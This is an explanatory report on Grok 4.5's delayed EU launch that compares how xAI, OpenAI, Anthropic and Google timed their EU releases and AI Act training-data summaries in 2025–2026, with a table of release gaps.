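Europeans had waited for Grok before, for other reasons. When xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, visitors to grok.com from the EU and the UK saw a "coming soon" message with no date. MSPoweruser quotes xAI as saying it was "prioritizing compliance with local data protection and privacy laws". It is unclear how long the wait lasted.

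The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cannot have required that delay, because they did not apply until August 2025. The same message also covered the UK, where the Act doesn't apply. Privacy questions are also more prominent for a consumer chatbot than for a coding tool, since millions of people may enter personal information and the company may want to train on their conversations.

An even earlier delay, in 2024, did not affect the UK, where users waited alongside those in the EU in 2025. According to Wikipedia, Grok became available in the UK on 4 May 2024 but not yet elsewhere in Europe because of the approaching AI Act. xAI may have been acting cautiously, but the Act had not yet entered into force and so did not require the delay.

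### GPT-5.6 and the US government

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the closest comparison because it became generally available on 9 July 2026, the day after Grok 4.5. It was also late, but because the US government had asked OpenAI to start with a limited preview, which began on 26 June.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday* reports that the Department of Commerce approved the public release after the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, ran more tests. OpenAI complained that the hold kept its best tools from developers and companies. The hold lasted 13 days and applied to the general public worldwide. If Grok 4.5 became available in the EU on 14 July, its delay there was less than half as long.

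The EU had binding rules but did not require approval before a release. OpenAI waited for the US government's approval even though, as The Decoder notes, the US had no binding standards for releasing such models.

OpenAI does not seem to have imposed a further wait on EU customers for GPT-5.6. There is no known EU exclusion for the model, and one EU customer wrote in Cursor's feedback thread that they could normally see other new models when they came out, though the remark wasn't specifically about GPT-5.6. General access in the EU therefore most likely began on 9 July.

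OpenAI may have published the training-content summary for its cheapest GPT-5.6 model after releasing the model. AIAL's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) lists the model as published on 9 July and the summary as last updated on 23 July. If that was the summary's first version and the model was available in the EU from 9 July, OpenAI published the summary two weeks late. The 23 July version could also be a revision of an earlier summary.

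AIAL found no summary for the more powerful GPT-5.6 Sol or for a third version, Terra, possibly because OpenAI counted them as covered by another filing. In its summary for GPT-5.5, OpenAI wrote that the information on types and amounts of data also applied to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) suggests that Sol might not need its own summary if it is based on Luna. AIAL still plans to treat such models as separate in future assessments, partly because both probably carry systemic risk.

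### OpenAI's other filings

GPT-5.2 is the clearest example of OpenAI releasing a model before publishing its summary. OpenAI says it put the model on the EU market on 11 December 2025, the same day it released it elsewhere. The first version of the summary is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months later and three days before the Commission could begin imposing fines.

By September, OpenAI was preparing the document before release. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September and gives an EU market date of 3 September. OpenAI had used training data collected as late as 6 August, four weeks before the EU release, so a recent training cutoff evidently did not require a long wait.

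OpenAI also had a slightly simpler route into the EU. Its Irish subsidiary is the provider named in the filing, so it did not have to appoint an outside representative as xAI did. This probably made little difference in July, because xAI already had one by then.

Providers can reuse much of the text in these summaries. Several passages in xAI's August version match OpenAI's September filing almost word for word, including the descriptions of languages and synthetic data and the sentence about websites linked to piracy. Either company may have borrowed from the other's earlier documents, or both may have worked from the same legal advice. Once a provider has this wording, it can probably adapt the summary for a new model quickly, whereas the safety tests for the Code of Practice take much more work.

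### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's largest known interruption in 2026 also resulted from US government action. According to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*, the company shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the US government cut off access for foreign nationals. This would have affected customers in Japan or Canada as well as those in the EU. It was a withdrawal after launch under US policy, so it can't be used to measure a delay under the AI Act.

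When Maynard reviewed the field in July, Anthropic had not yet published a summary for Fable 5 on the EU's template and instead described its training data in a paragraph of the model card. By 7 August, AIAL had found a dedicated page where Anthropic published separate summaries for different models, each with its own EU market date. The company seems to have caught up around the time enforcement began.

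Anthropic has also applied one EU requirement to customers everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* reports that the company signed a code on AI-generated content, separate from the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and began adding machine-readable marks to Claude's text and images. A company that builds one version for all its markets has less reason to delay its EU release, although it still has to complete any documents that only the EU requires.

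Google's best-documented case is Gemini 3, launched in November 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticized Google for publishing only a brief description of the training data in the model card. It made the same criticism of OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, five days after the rules took effect. Neither company had published the detailed summary that the template requires, and neither is known to have held its model back in the EU for that reason.

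Google has since published a summary, but AIAL objects that a single document covers a broad family of Gemini models despite differences in their training. Using one document may give Google less to prepare for each launch, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a particular version entered the EU market.

### Longer delays for other products

Some products took much longer than Grok 4.5 to reach the EU. OpenAI released Sora, its video generator, in December 2024 and opened it in the EU 81 days later, at the end of February 2025. Meta's social network Threads took 162 days, from July to December 2023. MSPoweruser blames European regulation for both delays.

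Threads is a social network, so its delay is very weak evidence about the rules for AI models. Sora is a closer comparison, but OpenAI opened it in the EU before the duties for general-purpose models applied. Deep Research was a feature within an existing chatbot, and a company can hold back a feature while the underlying models remain available.

Grok's arrival in Tesla cars was also delayed in parts of the EU. Teslarati's *Tesla rolls out xAI's Grok to vehicles across Europe* lists nine countries in the first group, seven of them in the EU. The AI Act applies throughout the EU, so its rules on placing a model on the market would not explain why drivers in Ireland got Grok before drivers in Poland.

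The table includes the cases with useful dates. Each model's gap is the time between general release elsewhere and general access in the EU. Limited previews do not count as releases.

| Model or product | Release elsewhere | EU date | Gap in days | Stated reason for a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threads | 5 July 2023 | 14 December 2023 | 162 | European regulation, according to MSPoweruser |
| Sora | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 81 | European regulation, according to MSPoweruser |
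| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Not established | Unknown | Data protection and privacy law |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 0 | No delay |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 in the filing | 6 | AI Act notification, according to Cursor staff |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | Probably 9 July 2026 | Probably 0 | No known EU delay; earlier US hold everywhere |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 0 | No delay |
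| GPT-6 Astra | Not confirmed | 3 September 2026 | Not confirmed | No known EU delay |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | Probably 21 September 2026 | Probably 0 | No known EU delay |

### How did other labs avoid the delay?

Grok 4.5 is the only model in the table with a known EU delay after the rules for general-purpose models took effect, so Cursor's customers were right to find the delay unusual. The other releases make it hard to argue that the AI Act forces every leading developer to launch later in Europe.

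Some rivals released their models first and published their summaries later, which partly answers the customer's question. Until August 2026 they could do this without an immediate risk of fines. SpaceXAI was more cautious with Grok 4.5 and had its summary ready before the EU market date. AIAL still counted 20 models without summaries on 7 August, so the start of enforcement had not ended the practice.

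The delay to Grok 4.5 more likely came from the safety framework or the Model Report than from the summary. OpenAI had signed the Code of Practice too, so it had similar deadlines for GPT-5.6. Its public filings do not show whether it had met them all by 9 July or released the model with some of the work unfinished.

The US hold may even have helped OpenAI in Europe. Selected partners were already using GPT-5.6 during the 13 days before its general release, which gave OpenAI extra time to finish any EU documents. SpaceXAI went straight to a general release outside the EU, so any unfinished European work meant a delay that customers could see.

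Experience could also be part of the answer. Maynard notes that Grok 4.5's summary was the first xAI had published on the EU template, and the company may have been completing other steps for the first time too. It could then reuse the framework, contacts and much of the wording for later models. This would explain why Grok 4.7 apparently arrived on time despite its new base model.

The approaching fines are a competing explanation, because they gave SpaceXAI a strong reason to prepare its August and September releases earlier, whether or not it had learned anything from July. SpaceXAI has also made only two later releases of its main Grok model, and only one has a confirmed EU date. These releases are enough to reject the customer's fear that every new Grok would be late, but a future model could still miss its first day in the EU if SpaceXAI starts preparing too late.
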